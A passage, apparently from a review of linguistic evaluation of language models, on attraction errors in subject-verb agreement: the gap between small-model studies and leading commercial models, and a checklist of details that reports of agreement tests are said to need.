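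Detailed studies of attractors largely leave out the strongest models. These studies need token probabilities, and often activations, so they mostly use small models with public weights. Von der Malsburg and Padó's largest model had 4 billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues' had about one billion. An attraction error in such a model is weak evidence that a leading commercial model would make it, particularly since agreement scores tend to rise with model size. Explanations of a small model's successes may not apply to a large model either. The large model may well get the same sentences right by a different mechanism, since one small model changed its circuit during training.

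The evidence about the strongest models is mostly their fluent text, plus occasional prompts. Futrell and Mahowald asked recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical, where "glart" is an invented noun and verb, and thought the answers excellent. They don't recommend one-off prompts as a method. A model that writes fluently is very unlikely to make frequent agreement errors, but fluent text is a poor test of rare ones. If 5% of verbs have an attractor and a model gets 2% of those wrong, it makes on average one error in 1,000 verbs, which a reader could easily miss. It is reasonable to claim that these models nearly always produce the correct form, but not that researchers know how they do so.

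### What a report of an agreement test should state

Graichen and colleagues found that articles often left out basic details, including the full name of the model. Only 11 of the 25 articles with usable BLiMP scores gave any results by phenomenon. To judge a claim about agreement, a reader needs to know:

- **The model:** its exact version, size and tokeniser, what is known of its training text, and whether it has had chat training.
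- **The sentences:** their language, source and constructions, how many different nouns and verbs they use, and which nouns count as attractors.
- **The scoring:** whether it compares verbs or whole sentences, how it treats split words, and what instructions or examples come before each item.
- **The results:** accuracy in every condition, including sentences of the same length without an attractor, with the number of items and the margin of error.
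- **The shortcuts:** which simple rules the test can rule out, and what each of them would score.
- **The human comparison, if there is one:** whether people saw the same sentences with the same instructions and practice.
- **The claim:** whether it concerns a preference, a representation of the subject or a grammar, and what evidence besides the score supports anything beyond a preference.
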